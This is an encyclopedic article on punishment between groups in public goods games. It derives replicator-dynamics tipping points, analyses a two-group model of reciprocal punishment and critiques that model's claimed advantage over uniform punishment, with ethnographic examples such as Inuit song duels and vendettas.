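# Punishment between groups and the evolution of cooperation

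## Free riding, punishment and populations divided into groups

Punishment between groups is costly punishment whose targets depend partly on the group they belong to. For example, workers may sanction managers but not one another, and a family may avenge a killing on the killer's relatives. The subject is part of game theory and the study of social evolution, and it draws on anthropology and experimental economics. It grew out of the older question of how unrelated individuals keep up a joint effort when each could profit from it without helping. Most studies of this question assume a single undivided population in which anyone may punish any shirker. Dividing the population changes who can punish whom, and so may change whether cooperation lasts. The undivided case comes first here because every model of divided populations starts from it.

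### The public goods game

The standard model of a joint effort is the public goods game. Each of N players decides whether to pay 1 into a common pool, which is then multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among all N players, including those who paid nothing. Players who pay are called cooperators, and those who don't are called defectors, or free riders. Each unit returns only r/N to the player who paid it, so a player loses by paying whenever r is below N, although the group as a whole gains whenever r is above 1.

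Sigmund's review *Punish or perish?* (2007) gives an example in which six players hold $10 each. They may put the money into a pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among all six. If everybody contributes, each player ends up with $30. If one player keeps the $10, the pool of $50 becomes $150 and each player receives $25, so the five cooperators end up with $25 and the defector with $35. Whatever the others do, a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar contributed, so a player who cares only about money keeps the $10. If all six reason that way, each goes home with $10 instead of $30.

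People in laboratory experiments start out more generous than this. In the experiments by the economists Fehr and Gächter that Sigmund reviews, players contributed slightly more than half of their money on average, but their contributions fell as the rounds went on.

### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter then added a second stage, in which each player could pay to have another player fined. This is called peer punishment. The punisher pays the punishment cost λ, and the target loses the fine γ. Contributions rose quickly to almost 100%. They rose even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so that a punisher never met the same target again and any improvement in the target's behavior benefited strangers.

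Some writers use "punishment" more broadly, for any unpleasant response to cheating, including a refusal to help the cheat next time. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, keep the word for acts that leave the punisher worse off, at least for a while. They do so because withholding help is easy to explain (it saves effort), whereas accepting a loss to harm somebody is not. "Sanction" covers both, and the difference matters most outside the laboratory, where people can often just walk away.

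Punishment can raise contributions without making anyone richer, because the money spent on punishing and the money taken in fines are both destroyed. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest experiments on this, with 7,100 participants in 360 conditions. They varied 14 features of the game and compared each version with and without punishment. Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what the players held, but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody does. In a second wave of new games, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance. The effect on earnings ranged from a 43% gain in some settings to a 44% loss in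 others, and the best single predictor was whether the players could talk to each other. A finding that some arrangement "promotes cooperation" therefore does not show whether the cooperators are better off.

### The tipping point

Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether punishment can sustain cooperation over many generations or many rounds of imitation. Most of these models use replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds that of its rivals, either because successful animals leave more offspring or because people copy those who do well. Let x be the share of cooperators and ẋ its rate of change. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, write the rule for two strategies as ẋ = x(1−x)[W_C − W_D], where W_C and W_D are the average payoffs of cooperators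 and defectors. The factor x(1−x) is zero when either strategy is absent, so a strategy that nobody uses cannot spread.

To fill in the payoffs one must know who meets whom. In a well-mixed population, a player's N−1 companions are a random draw from everybody. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, use such a population as the baseline for their work on divided ones, and in it they assume uniform punishment: every cooperator punishes every defector in the same game. Take a player whose companions include n_C cooperators and n_D defectors. The payoffs are

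cooperator: r(n_C + 1)/N − 1 − λn_D

defector: rn_C/N − γn_C

On average n_C is (N−1)x and n_D is (N−1)(1−x). When one subtracts the second payoff from the first, the player's share of what the companions contributed drops out, because cooperators and defectors receive it alike. That leaves

ẋ = x(1−x)[r/N − 1 − λ(N−1)(1−x) + γ(N−1)x]

The first part of the bracket, r/N − 1, is the loss on one's own contribution. Next comes the expense of punishing the defectors one can expect to meet, and last the fines one escapes by not being a defector. As cooperators become more common, the expense shrinks and the escaped fines grow, so the bracket rises in a straight line with slope (γ+λ)(N−1). (Feng and colleagues print the slope as γ(N−1), a slip that does not affect their formula for the tipping point.) Collecting the terms in x and setting the bracket to zero gives

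x* = [(N−1)λ + 1 − r/N] / [(N−1)(γ+λ)]

Suppose there are five players, with r = 4, a fine of 0.8 and a punishment cost of 0.1. A contribution of 1 returns 0.8 to the contributor, a loss of 0.2. The bracket is −0.2 − 0.4(1−x) + 3.2x, or 3.6x − 0.6, which is zero at x* = 1/6. Cooperation dies out if fewer than one player in six cooperates at the start, and takes over completely if more do. A population at exactly one sixth would stay there, but any small change would move it towards all cooperation or none, so this equilibrium is a tipping point where we would not expect to find a population.

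A population made up entirely of defectors is stable, and so is one made up entirely of cooperators. A lone cooperator among defectors contributes 1, gets 0.8 back and spends 0.4 on punishing its four companions, for a total of −0.6, while defectors elsewhere earn zero. A lone defector among cooperators receives 3.2 from the pool and loses all of it to four fines of 0.8, while cooperators in the rest of the population earn 3 each. Neither newcomer can spread. Without punishment, the bracket would be −0.2 everywhere and cooperation would vanish from any starting point. Punishment therefore makes full cooperation stable, but full defection remains stable too.

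How large the good outcome's territory is depends on the numbers. These are values for five players:

| r | Fine γ | Cost λ | Tipping point x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 4.8 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | none: defection always wins |

Full cooperation is stable only if the fines that cooperators impose on a lone defector, γ(N−1), exceed the net loss from contributing, 1 − r/N. In the last row, the fines total 0.2 and the loss is 0.6. Full defection is stable whenever r is below N[1 + λ(N−1)]. With a punishment cost of 0.1, that limit is 7, although contributing brings a net gain once r exceeds 5. At r = 6, a lone cooperator would therefore gain from contributing, but having to punish every defector turns that gain into a net loss.

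This does not explain how punishers first became common enough to pass the tipping point. Sigmund discusses one answer, from a model by Fowler, which is that people can often decline to take part. When defectors are very common, joining the effort is likely to leave a player worse off, so most players stay out. If the few who still take part happen to be cooperators, they can do well, and cooperation and punishment start again from small numbers.

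### Cooperators who do not punish, and punishers who do not cooperate

In the model above, a cooperator has no choice about punishing. When contributing and punishing are separate decisions, a player can contribute to the pool and leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free riding. This is possible in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), where cooperators, defectors and punishers are three strategies. In a game with n_D defectors, a player who contributes but doesn't punish saves λn_D and loses nothing, since the return from the pool is the same and punishers fine only those who fail to contribute.

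Non-punishing cooperators displace punishers slowly, because the two earn exactly the same when there are no defectors. The share of non-punishers can still drift upwards by chance, and they do slightly better than punishers if a few defectors turn up now and then. In the worked example, a rare defector saves 0.2 by not contributing and loses on average 3.2p in fines, where p is the share of punishers among the contributors. Defectors therefore cannot spread as long as p is above 1/16. Punishers could dwindle from the whole population to about 6% with no visible change in contributions, and after that, defectors would take over.

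Sigmund points out that punishing the non-punishers invites a third order of free riders, who punish defectors but not non-punishers, and so on upwards, and that experiments had found no evidence of such higher-order punishment. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (2021) lists other solutions, including voluntary participation, reputation, selection between groups and network structure, all of which help cooperation even without punishment. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) proposes stricter judgement of reputations. Its reciprocators help after they have received help, otherwise help only those in good standing, and punish those in bad standing. A player who helps everybody loses good standing by helping defectors, and becomes a target for punishment too. Defectors never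 die out in this model, and their continued presence exposes the second-order free riders. The mechanism works only if reciprocators are common enough at the start, and it relies on everyone seeing everyone's reputation without error, which is hard to achieve in a large population.

The problem does not arise for Feng and colleagues, because every cooperator punishes in both their undivided and their divided population. Their results therefore concern how enforcement works once people are willing to enforce, and cannot explain why people are willing.

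The other complication is antisocial punishment, which means punishing those who cooperate. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat, play the same game. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round, each token put in the pool returned 0.4 to every member, and a player could spend one token to take three from another member. In some cities, players punished almost only low contributors. In others, they punished people who had given at least as much as themselves just as heavily as they punished free riders.

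With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative. Fining low contributors did little to raise their contributions where antisocial punishment was common, probably because players there risked a fine even when they gave enough. Across the 16 cities, the level of antisocial punishment and the increase in contributions after a fine had a correlation of −0.87.

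A fine counts as antisocial if the target gave at least as much as the punisher, even if neither cooperated much. For example, a player who gave three tokens and fined one who gave five counts as antisocial. The correlation between cities also doesn't show whether antisocial punishment reduces cooperation or low cooperation causes antisocial punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) describes an experiment that set the share of cooperators directly in a two-player game, where more cooperation produced more antisocial punishment. This makes it unlikely that low cooperation causes antisocial punishment, and fits better with antisocial punishment reducing cooperation.

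Revenge partly explains why players punished cooperators. Across the whole sample, players who had been fined in one round punished cooperators more in the next. They could not see who had fined them, but high contributors were the most likely to have done it, so players retaliated against them as a group. Punishment of cooperators is also a problem for theory. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) reviews models that allow every kind of punishment, not just punishment of defectors, and in some of these punishment no longer helps cooperation.

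### Labels and structure

Players in these experiments could base punishment only on one another's contributions. Outside the laboratory, people also know each other's clan, rank or job, and can make punishment depend on it. A group here is any set of individuals whom others can recognise and treat by a different rule. It may be based on identity (kin, village, nationality), class or role (managers and workers, males and females). Feng and colleagues use a separate term, "working group", for the N players who share a pool, and one working group may contain members of several identity groups.

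Groups can affect cooperation in two ways, and models often include only one of them. A group may be just a label, so that everyone still meets at random but punishers check the label before deciding whom to fine. Feng and colleagues model a divided population in which cooperators of each group fine only defectors of the other. They describe the division as "purely a labeling", and the working groups are as mixed as before. A group may also limit who meets whom, as when two villages have few roads between them.

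Perc and colleagues distinguish two things that population structure can change, which are whom players interact with in the game and whom they compare themselves with and copy. On a square lattice, for instance, players share pools only with others close by and imitate only immediate neighbours. Clusters of cooperators can then survive without punishment because those inside the cluster mostly meet each other. If cooperation survived in a model with both lattice neighbourhoods and punishment between groups, one would have to run the model again without punishment before attributing its survival to punishment.

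By this test, the two-group model has a little more structure than its description suggests. Its working groups are random, but its equations compare each group's cooperators only with defectors of the same group, so workers in effect copy successful workers and never managers. This is sensible where the groups are roles that people cannot exchange, but it is a substantive assumption for two parties or two neighbourhoods, whose members can watch and imitate each other.

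### Who may punish whom, and for what

When a population is divided into groups, a rule for punishing defectors must also specify who may punish whom. In intergroup punishment, members of one group punish members of another. It is reciprocal if each group can punish the other and one-sided if only one can. In in-group policing, a group punishes its own wrongdoers, including for wrongs done to outsiders. In third-party punishment, the punisher is an observer whom the offence did not harm, and may belong to either group or to neither.

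The offence also needs to be specified. It may be a failure to contribute to a pool that both groups share, an injury to one group by a member of the other, or nothing more than belonging to the wrong group. The penalty may fall on the offender alone or, under collective liability, on any member of the offender's group. Any of these offences can be combined with either kind of penalty. A clan might hold a whole rival clan liable for a theft, or it might demand that the rival clan hand over the thief, and the thief's cousins would have very different incentives in the two cases.

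The song duels of the Inuit are a poor example of punishment between distinct parts of a population, though Feng and colleagues begin with them, citing a 1954 book by the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel. Hoebel's earlier article, *Law-Ways of the Primitive Eskimos* (1941), describes the custom at length. Two people with a grudge, often men who had quarrelled over a woman, took turns to ridicule each other in song before the assembled community. One singer pretended to sew up his opponent's mouth and then stuffed it with blubber. Applause decided the winner, who gained prestige but no compensation. The verdict did not depend on who had been in the right, and people expected the two to be on good terms afterwards, with an exchange of presents among the Iglulik.

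Later accounts make the duels look even less like enforcement. Graburn, who did fieldwork in the eastern Canadian Arctic, describes in *Eskimo Law in Light of Self- and Group-interest* long-standing pairs of singing partners whose contests were mostly entertainment and occasionally got rid of a minor irritation. According to Briggs (2000), in *Conflict Management in a Modern Inuit Community*, the songs hid the real grievance, which helped both singers rejoin the community. Some of the songs Hoebel prints are blunter, such as one in which a deserted husband sings about the thief who took his wife. The opponents faced each other as individuals. The closest thing to a group was in West Greenland, where the singer's household learned the songs and joined in as a chorus. Song duels are reciprocal, but singers do not choose their targets by group and the duels hardly depend on the offence, so they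 cannot show that balanced punishment between groups sustains cooperation.

A strike against managers comes much closer. Feng and colleagues mention that managers discipline staff and that staff answer with collective action, slower work or complaints to those higher up. Strikers give up wages to impose a loss, and they choose the target by role. Enforcement runs in both directions, but the two sides have different tools and unequal power. Managers can discipline one worker with little loss to themselves, while a worker who stops work alone achieves almost nothing. The loss from a strike usually falls on the firm as a whole, including managers who opposed the decision that caused it, which makes liability collective. An employee who keeps working is a second-order free rider, since they draw full pay and still enjoy any concession the strikers win. A strike may lack a clear offence, however.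 It is punishment if the managers broke an agreement, but closer to bargaining if the staff simply want a larger share.

In a vendetta, at least the punishing side acts as a group. Among most of the peoples in Hoebel's survey, the relatives of a murdered person had to kill the murderer, sometimes years later. The avengers act because of kinship, but their target is still the individual killer. Liability becomes collective when the avengers may kill any of the killer's relatives instead, and Hoebel describes a case that goes further. In 1905, after a quarrel among the Copper Inuit had led to several killings, the local people decided to wipe out the family of one killer, who had come from elsewhere, so that nobody would be left to take revenge. They killed the father, and one son escaped. Whether the threat of such retaliation can keep the peace between groups, as an equilibrium of a repeated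 game, is a separate question from whether the retaliation is just.

Hoebel also describes a way of avoiding the feud. A man who killed repeatedly became a danger to everyone, and a headman could seek the whole community's consent to execute him. Close relatives sometimes carried out the execution. In 1921, villagers gave a headman the task of killing his own brother, who had killed one man and wounded others in fits of violence, and he did so. Because the executed man's family had agreed to his death, nobody had a claim to vengeance. This in-group policing removed the reason for punishment between families.

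All of these differ from competition between groups, in which one group harms another because it gains from the other's loss. A group may raid another for food, for example, without having been wronged. Such competition can still favour punishment within each group. In some of the models that Sigmund reviews, groups that punish their free riders survive and other groups die out, but the groups punish only their own members. In vervet monkeys, competition between groups and punishment within them occur together. Raihani and Bshary report that during encounters between rival groups, males punish females of their own group for starting attacks, while females punish the group's males for failing to join in.

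It can be difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether punishers are trying to enforce cooperation or to get ahead of their targets. Raihani and Bshary argue that much apparent enforcement is an attempt to get ahead. At the prices Herrmann and colleagues used, a player who spends one token to take away three gains two relative to the victim, whether or not the victim ever behaves better. A group that can fine another on those terms has a reason to do so even when the other group cooperates. Paying to harm outsiders is therefore weak evidence of enforcement, unless people also spare the outsiders who cooperate.

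## Reciprocal punishment between two groups

In the two-group model by Feng and colleagues, players do not punish outsiders who cooperate. An example would be two villages that maintain one irrigation channel, with work crews drawn at random from both. Crew members who do their share impose fines on shirkers from the other village but not on those from their own. The model can be used to test whether this rule keeps everybody contributing, and whether it does so better than a rule under which everyone punishes every shirker.

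### Payoffs and equations

Group A makes up a share α of the population and group B the remaining 1 − α. Because working groups form at random, a player's companions come from A and B in proportion to their sizes. In the general model, the fine and the punishment cost can differ between A and B, but here both groups have the same fine γ and cost λ.

Take a player from A whose companions include n_C cooperators, counting both groups. Among the companions from B, b_C are cooperators and b_D are defectors. The payoffs are

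cooperator in A: r(n_C + 1)/N − 1 − λb_D

defector in A: rn_C/N − γb_C

Players in B have the same payoffs with the groups exchanged. Everyone shares in the whole pool, so a player benefits equally from a contribution by a member of either group. The payoffs depend on group membership only through the punishment terms.

Let x_A stand for group A's cooperators as a share of the whole population. It runs from 0, when nobody in A cooperates, to α, when everybody in A does. Likewise x_B runs from 0 to 1 − α. A player can then expect to meet (N−1)x_B cooperators and (N−1)(1−α−x_B) defectors from B. When one subtracts the defector's payoff from the cooperator's, the companions' contributions drop out as they did in the undivided population, and the replicator equations are

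ẋ_A = x_A(α − x_A)[r/N − 1 − λ(N−1)(1−α−x_B) + γ(N−1)x_B]

ẋ_B = x_B(1−α − x_B)[r/N − 1 − λ(N−1)(α−x_A) + γ(N−1)x_A]

The bracket for A contains x_B but not x_A, so whether cooperation is advantageous in A depends entirely on how common it is in B, and vice versa. If all of a villager's neighbours start shirking, the villager's own incentive to work stays the same, at least until the other village responds.

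The factor in front of each bracket also affects how fast a group changes. For A, the factor is α times what it would be if A were a separate population, so a group with 40% of the people changes at 40% of the usual speed. This would happen if players encountered people to imitate throughout the population but copied only those in their own group. The speeds do not affect where the equilibria are or whether they are stable, but when the groups differ in size, they do affect which starting points lead to cooperation.

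### Five equilibria

The population stops changing when, for each group, either only one strategy is left or the bracket is zero. Feng and colleagues find five such states, whose stability for r between 1 and N is as follows.

| State | x_A | x_B | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | 0 | 0 | Always |
| Only A cooperates | α | 0 | Never |
| Only B cooperates | 0 | 1 − α | Never |
| Everyone cooperates | α | 1 − α | If the fines are large enough |
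| Both groups mixed | x_A* | x_B* | Never |

A state in which one group cooperates and the other defects cannot last. Suppose that everyone in A cooperates and everyone in B defects. A's cooperators give up some of their payoff to punish every B player they meet, and B has no cooperators to punish them if they defect. Players in A therefore do better by defecting. Meanwhile, A's punishment may be pushing B towards cooperation, so the population can end up either cooperating or defecting.

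To find the mixed equilibrium, one sets both brackets to zero:

x_A* = [1 − r/N + λ(N−1)α] / [(N−1)(γ+λ)]

x_B* = [1 − r/N + λ(N−1)(1−α)] / [(N−1)(γ+λ)]

The first line, which comes from B's equation, gives the amount of cooperation in A at which members of B do equally well by contributing or defecting.

Now disturb this equilibrium slightly, so that A's cooperators exceed x_A* by u and B's exceed x_B* by v. For small disturbances,

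u̇ = K_A v and v̇ = K_B u

with K_A = (N−1)(γ+λ)x_A*(α − x_A*) and K_B = (N−1)(γ+λ)x_B*(1−α − x_B*). Both constants are positive. If each group has slightly too many cooperators, each excess feeds the other and both grow. If each has slightly too few, both shortfalls grow. When one group has too many and the other too few, the two can die away together, but only if they stand in exactly the right proportion. The eigenvalues, which give the rates of growth along the two special directions, are +√(K_A K_B) and −√(K_A K_B). A single positive eigenvalue makes an equilibrium unstable, and one that attracts along one direction while repelling along another is called a saddle.

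*Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) independently supports this. It studies pairs of populations with two strategies each, including the case where payoffs depend only on what the other population does. In that case, an equilibrium with both strategies present in both populations is either a saddle or a centre, which the populations circle without getting closer, so it is never an attractor. Players in the paper meet in pairs, but the averaged equations have the same form as those above. A centre would require cooperation in A to encourage cooperation in B while cooperation in B discouraged it in A, or the reverse. Fines and punishment costs make both effects positive, so the equilibrium here is a saddle.

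Dividing a population into roles can make a stable mixture of strategies unstable. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the example of the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource and each either fights or yields. In a single population without roles, a mixture of fighters and yielders is an attractor. If owners of a resource meet only intruders, the mixture becomes a saddle, and the population moves to a state where all owners fight and all intruders yield, or the reverse.

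Feng and colleagues derive the eigenvalues in their appendix and conclude, correctly, that the mixed equilibrium is a saddle. In the main text, however, they write that it becomes stable once r is high enough, and they describe a population as converging to it. The mistake is understandable, because the mixed equilibrium first appears at exactly the value of r at which full cooperation becomes stable. (The condition x_A* < α simplifies to 1 − r/N < γ(N−1)α, which is also the condition for B's members to go on cooperating when everybody else does.)

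The population they describe has N = 5, r = 3, α = 0.4, a fine of 0.4 and a cost of 0.2. It starts with x_A = 0.3 and x_B = 0.4, so three quarters of A and two thirds of B cooperate. This is just on the cooperative side of an unstable saddle point at x_A = 0.30 and x_B = 0.37, so the equations lead to x_A = 0.4 and x_B = 0.6, where everyone in both groups cooperates. If x_B started at 0.36 instead, they would lead to universal defection.

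### How large the fines must be

As in the undivided population, full cooperation is stable only if a lone defector loses more in fines than the 1 − r/N it saves. A defector in A can expect (N−1)(1−α) companions from B, and each of them takes γ. Defection therefore cannot spread in A if γ(N−1)(1−α) exceeds 1 − r/N. In B the fines come from A's members, and γ(N−1)α must exceed the same amount. Full cooperation needs both, so the smaller group's share decides the matter:

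r > N[1 − (N−1)γ·min(α, 1−α)]

With N = 5, α = 0.4 and γ = 0.4, a defector in A meets 2.4 members of B on average and loses 0.96 in fines, while a defector in B meets only 1.6 members of A and loses 0.64. Full cooperation is therefore stable only if defecting saves less than 0.64, which requires r/5 to be above 0.36 and r above 1.8. Uniform punishment with the same fine would take 1.6 from a lone defector in either group, which is more than anyone could save by defecting, so full cooperation would be stable at every r.

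Members of the larger group are the harder ones to restrain, because only the smaller group may punish them and they don't often meet its members. The further the groups are from equal size, the worse this gets. With five players and a fine of 0.4, the thresholds are:

| Share of the smaller group | Fines on a lone defector in the larger group | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
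| 0.3 | 0.48 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 4.2 |

A minority of one in ten does little to restrain the other nine, since contributors get back at least what they put in once r reaches 5. Equal fines and equal costs do not balance enforcement in practice, because the majority can punish the minority far more often than the reverse.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the threshold of 1.8 by starting a population at x_A = 0.4 and x_B = 0.47 and varying r. As expected, group B moves to full cooperation only when r is above 1.8. Group A stays at 0.4 throughout, which they take as a sign that cooperation sustains itself above a certain level. But x_A = 0.4 means that everyone in group A cooperates. Because the group starts with no defectors, it can never acquire any. If A had even a few defectors, they would spread as soon as B's cooperators became scarce. The example therefore tests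 whether B will move to full cooperation when A cannot change, but provides little evidence about whether cooperation in A would last.

### From a tipping point to a boundary

An undivided population has a single tipping point. With two groups, a curve separates the starting states that lead to cooperation from those that lead to defection. The curve passes through the saddle and slopes downwards, so extra cooperation in one group can make up for a lack of it in the other.

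How far it can do so is easy to calculate for groups of equal size, although Feng and colleagues trace the curve numerically and do not give the formula below. Let p and q be the fractions of A and of B that cooperate, each running from 0 to 1. With N = 5, r = 2.5, a fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.2, the bracket for A is 1.4q − 0.9 and the bracket for B is 1.4p − 0.9. Both are zero when p and q are 0.643. If one divides one replicator equation by the other and integrates, the boundary turns out to consist of the pairs for which

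p^0.9 (1−p)^0.5 = q^0.9 (1−q)^0.5

with one group above 0.643 and the other below it. Some points on it are:

| Cooperating in one group | Needed in the other | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 46% | 63% |
| 90% | 31% | 60% |
| 95% | 20% | 58% |

If 90% of one village works, cooperation will rise in the other village even if only a third of its people work at first. Meanwhile, cooperation falls in the first village, because it must pay to punish the other village's many shirkers, and few cooperators there would fine its own. The outcome depends on which change is faster. The two villages together need slightly fewer cooperators when the cooperators are concentrated in one village, but the average share required only approaches one half as the split becomes more extreme, and never falls below it.

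Feng and colleagues plot the two groups' cooperation and find that the region leading to full cooperation grows with a higher r, a larger fine or a lower cost. The formula for the mixed equilibrium gives the same result. Raising r from 2.5 to 3.5 reduces the share needed in each group from the 64% above to 50%, and halving the cost instead reduces it to 58%.

### Comparison with uniform punishment

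Reciprocal punishment can keep cooperation going if enough people cooperate at the start and neither group is too small. In their abstract, Feng and colleagues also write that it promotes cooperation more effectively than uniform punishment when the fine and r are both low. This would be surprising, because both rules use the same fine and intergroup punishment leaves about half the shirkers a cooperator meets unpunished.

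The comparison that follows is a new calculation from their equations, not one they report. Suppose that the groups are of equal size and that the same fraction p of each cooperates. Then x_A and x_B both equal p/2, and both brackets become

r/N − 1 − (λ/2)(N−1)(1−p) + (γ/2)(N−1)p

This is the bracket for uniform punishment with both the fine and the cost halved. Half of a player's companions belong to the other group, so a cooperator can punish half as many defectors, and half as many cooperators can punish a defector. As long as the two groups behave alike, it doesn't matter which half of the companions a cooperator is allowed to punish.

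The tipping point differs from the uniform one only by the 2 in the numerator:

p* = [(N−1)λ + 2(1 − r/N)] / [(N−1)(γ+λ)]

Halving punishment halves the fines and costs but not the loss on one's own contribution, so this loss counts twice as much relative to them. Whenever r is below N, the tipping point is therefore higher under intergroup punishment than under uniform punishment. With N = 5, r = 2.5, λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the share that must cooperate at the start is 0.464 of the population under uniform punishment and 0.643 of each group under intergroup punishment.

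Nor do low fines help. The gap between the tipping points is (1 − r/N)/[(N−1)(γ+λ)], which grows as the fine gets smaller. With the other numbers unchanged, the comparison looks like this:

| Fine γ | Uniform: share of everyone | Intergroup: share of each group | Intergroup: A's cooperators as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | cooperation never stable | cooperation never stable |
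| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Uniform punishment can sustain cooperation here with any fine above 0.125, but intergroup punishment needs a fine above 0.25. With a fine between these values, the divided population always ends in defection.

The last column shows how Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They measure the intergroup tipping point by x_A*, group A's cooperators as a share of the whole population. If A is half the population, x_A* cannot exceed 0.5, but they compare it with the uniform tipping point, which can be as high as 1. So 0.321 looks lower than 0.464, although it means that 64% of group A must cooperate and that group B's cooperators must make up another 0.321 of the population.

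One of the paper's results confirms that it uses this measure. Feng and colleagues compare a uniform fine of 0.9 with an intergroup fine of 0.5 and find that the advantage passes from uniform to intergroup punishment at r = 3.5. At that value, the uniform tipping point and x_A* are both 0.25 of the population. But 0.25 of the population is half of group A, so at the supposed tie, uniform punishment needs cooperation from a quarter of the people it applies to, and intergroup punishment from half. If both tipping points are measured as shares of the people each rule applies to, the crossing moves to r = 6.1, where individuals gain from contributing even without punishment.

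(This crossing also sits awkwardly with the abstract, since it gives intergroup punishment the advantage at high r instead of low. The claim about low fines comes from a separate comparison at r = 2.5.)

The model does not support Feng and colleagues' explanation of the apparent advantage. They say that cooperators reach across into the other group at moderate fines, whereas at high fines each group becomes a "fortified bastion" that contains its own defectors. But cooperators in the model never punish within their own group, whatever the fine, and the reversal disappears once both tipping points are on the same scale.

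A more useful comparison is how much larger an intergroup fine must be than a uniform fine to have the same effect. In the example, an intergroup fine would have to be about 0.77 to match a uniform fine of 0.5. By the paper's measure, 0.28 would seem to be enough.

### Does it matter whom one punishes?

Intergroup punishment is lighter than punishment regardless of group because players don't punish members of their own group. Comparing the two rules at equal fines therefore mixes the effect of lighter punishment with the effect of choosing targets by group. Doubling the fine and the cost of punishing in the divided population corrects for the missing targets. If the groups are the same size and cooperate equally, the two rules then become identical, so choosing targets by group has no effect of its own.

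The group rule has some effect if the two groups start with different levels of cooperation. With the doubled values (a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.4), the divided population still has its saddle at 46% cooperation in each group. If 90% of one group cooperates, the other group needs nearly 7%, for an average of 48%. Under uniform punishment, the required average would be 46% however the cooperators were distributed, so the group rule adds only two percentage points even with this uneven start. When the uniform tipping point is above one half, an uneven start slightly lowers the requirement instead. Most of the difference between the rules in these examples comes from the amount of punishment.

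Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, study games in which only a random fraction of the cooperators punish each time. If at least one cooperator punishes, every defector pays a single fine, and the punishers split a cost equal to the total of the fines. In a well-mixed population, cooperation takes over from more starting points when a larger fraction punishes, so making punishment rarer gives no advantage there, as in the calculation above.

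On a square lattice, the same model behaves differently. With r = 4 and a fine of 2, defectors win if all cooperators punish. With no punishment, cooperators survive in small clusters among widespread defection. But if a random half of the cooperators punish, they eliminate the defectors. Constant punishment fails at the edges of clusters, where a few punishers face many defectors and bear the whole cost. Taking turns at random spreads this cost and keeps the edges smooth, which makes the clusters harder to invade. If punishing and non-punishing cooperators are permanent types instead, they separate in space and lose to the defectors.

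On a lattice, however, heavier punishment can work better. In *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies in the spatial public goods game*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2015) vary how likely cooperators are to punish. With r = 3.5 and a fine of 0.42, cooperators who always punished beat the defectors even when they started as 8% of the population. Those who punished 60% of the time died out when they faced defectors without other punishers, but survived when constant punishers were also present.

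These results matter for the next step Feng and colleagues propose, which is to put their two groups on a network. A rule that makes cooperators ignore defectors of their own group would reduce the payoff they lose by punishing at the edge of a cluster, and that alone might well increase cooperation. A comparison with full uniform punishment would not separate this effect from any effect of the division into groups. Separating them would also require simulating a population in which each cooperator punishes a random half of the defectors it meets. If the group rule still produced more cooperation, the division into groups would explain part of the increase.

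### Cooperation and welfare in finite populations

The replicator equations describe a population so large that chance plays no role, and it stays in whichever stable state it reaches. A finite population with occasional mutation can leave such a state, so Feng and colleagues also calculate the long-run fraction of time it spends in each possible composition. They measure cooperation as the average share of cooperators across these compositions, weighted by the time spent in each. They fix the punishment cost at 1, vary the fine from 0 to 5, and average over several mutation rates and strengths of selection.

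The divided population has more cooperation than the undivided one when the ratio of fine to cost is low, and less when the ratio is high. This seems to support the claim about low fines after all, and the measure of cooperation is not the problem here.

However, less punishment would produce the same pattern even if the group structure had no effect of its own. If mutations are rare, a small population spends nearly all its time with everybody cooperating or everybody defecting. In standard models of imitation, the balance between these two states depends on the cooperators' payoff advantage, averaged over all the mixtures between them. Fines and costs together add (N−1)(γ−λ)/2 to this average under uniform punishment, and half as much under intergroup punishment with equal groups. Halving this contribution helps cooperators if the fine is smaller than the cost, because punishers then lose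 more than defectors do, and hurts cooperators if the fine is larger. The lines should therefore cross near a fine-to-cost ratio of 1.

By this reasoning, punishment is harmful at low ratios, and intergroup punishment does better there because it involves less punishment. The population would do better still if nobody punished. The argument is only approximate, since a population with a high mutation rate spends much of its time in mixed states, and two groups can also be in states where one cooperates and the other doesn't. But the predicted direction is right at both low and high ratios, and Feng and colleagues compare the divided population only with uniform punishment at full strength, which cannot separate the two explanations.

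Low ratios of fine to cost are also unusual in experiments. Alsobay and colleagues let each coin spent on punishment take between one and four coins from the target, so the fine was never smaller than the cost. These ratios are above the crossing, where uniform punishment produces more cooperation in the calculation.

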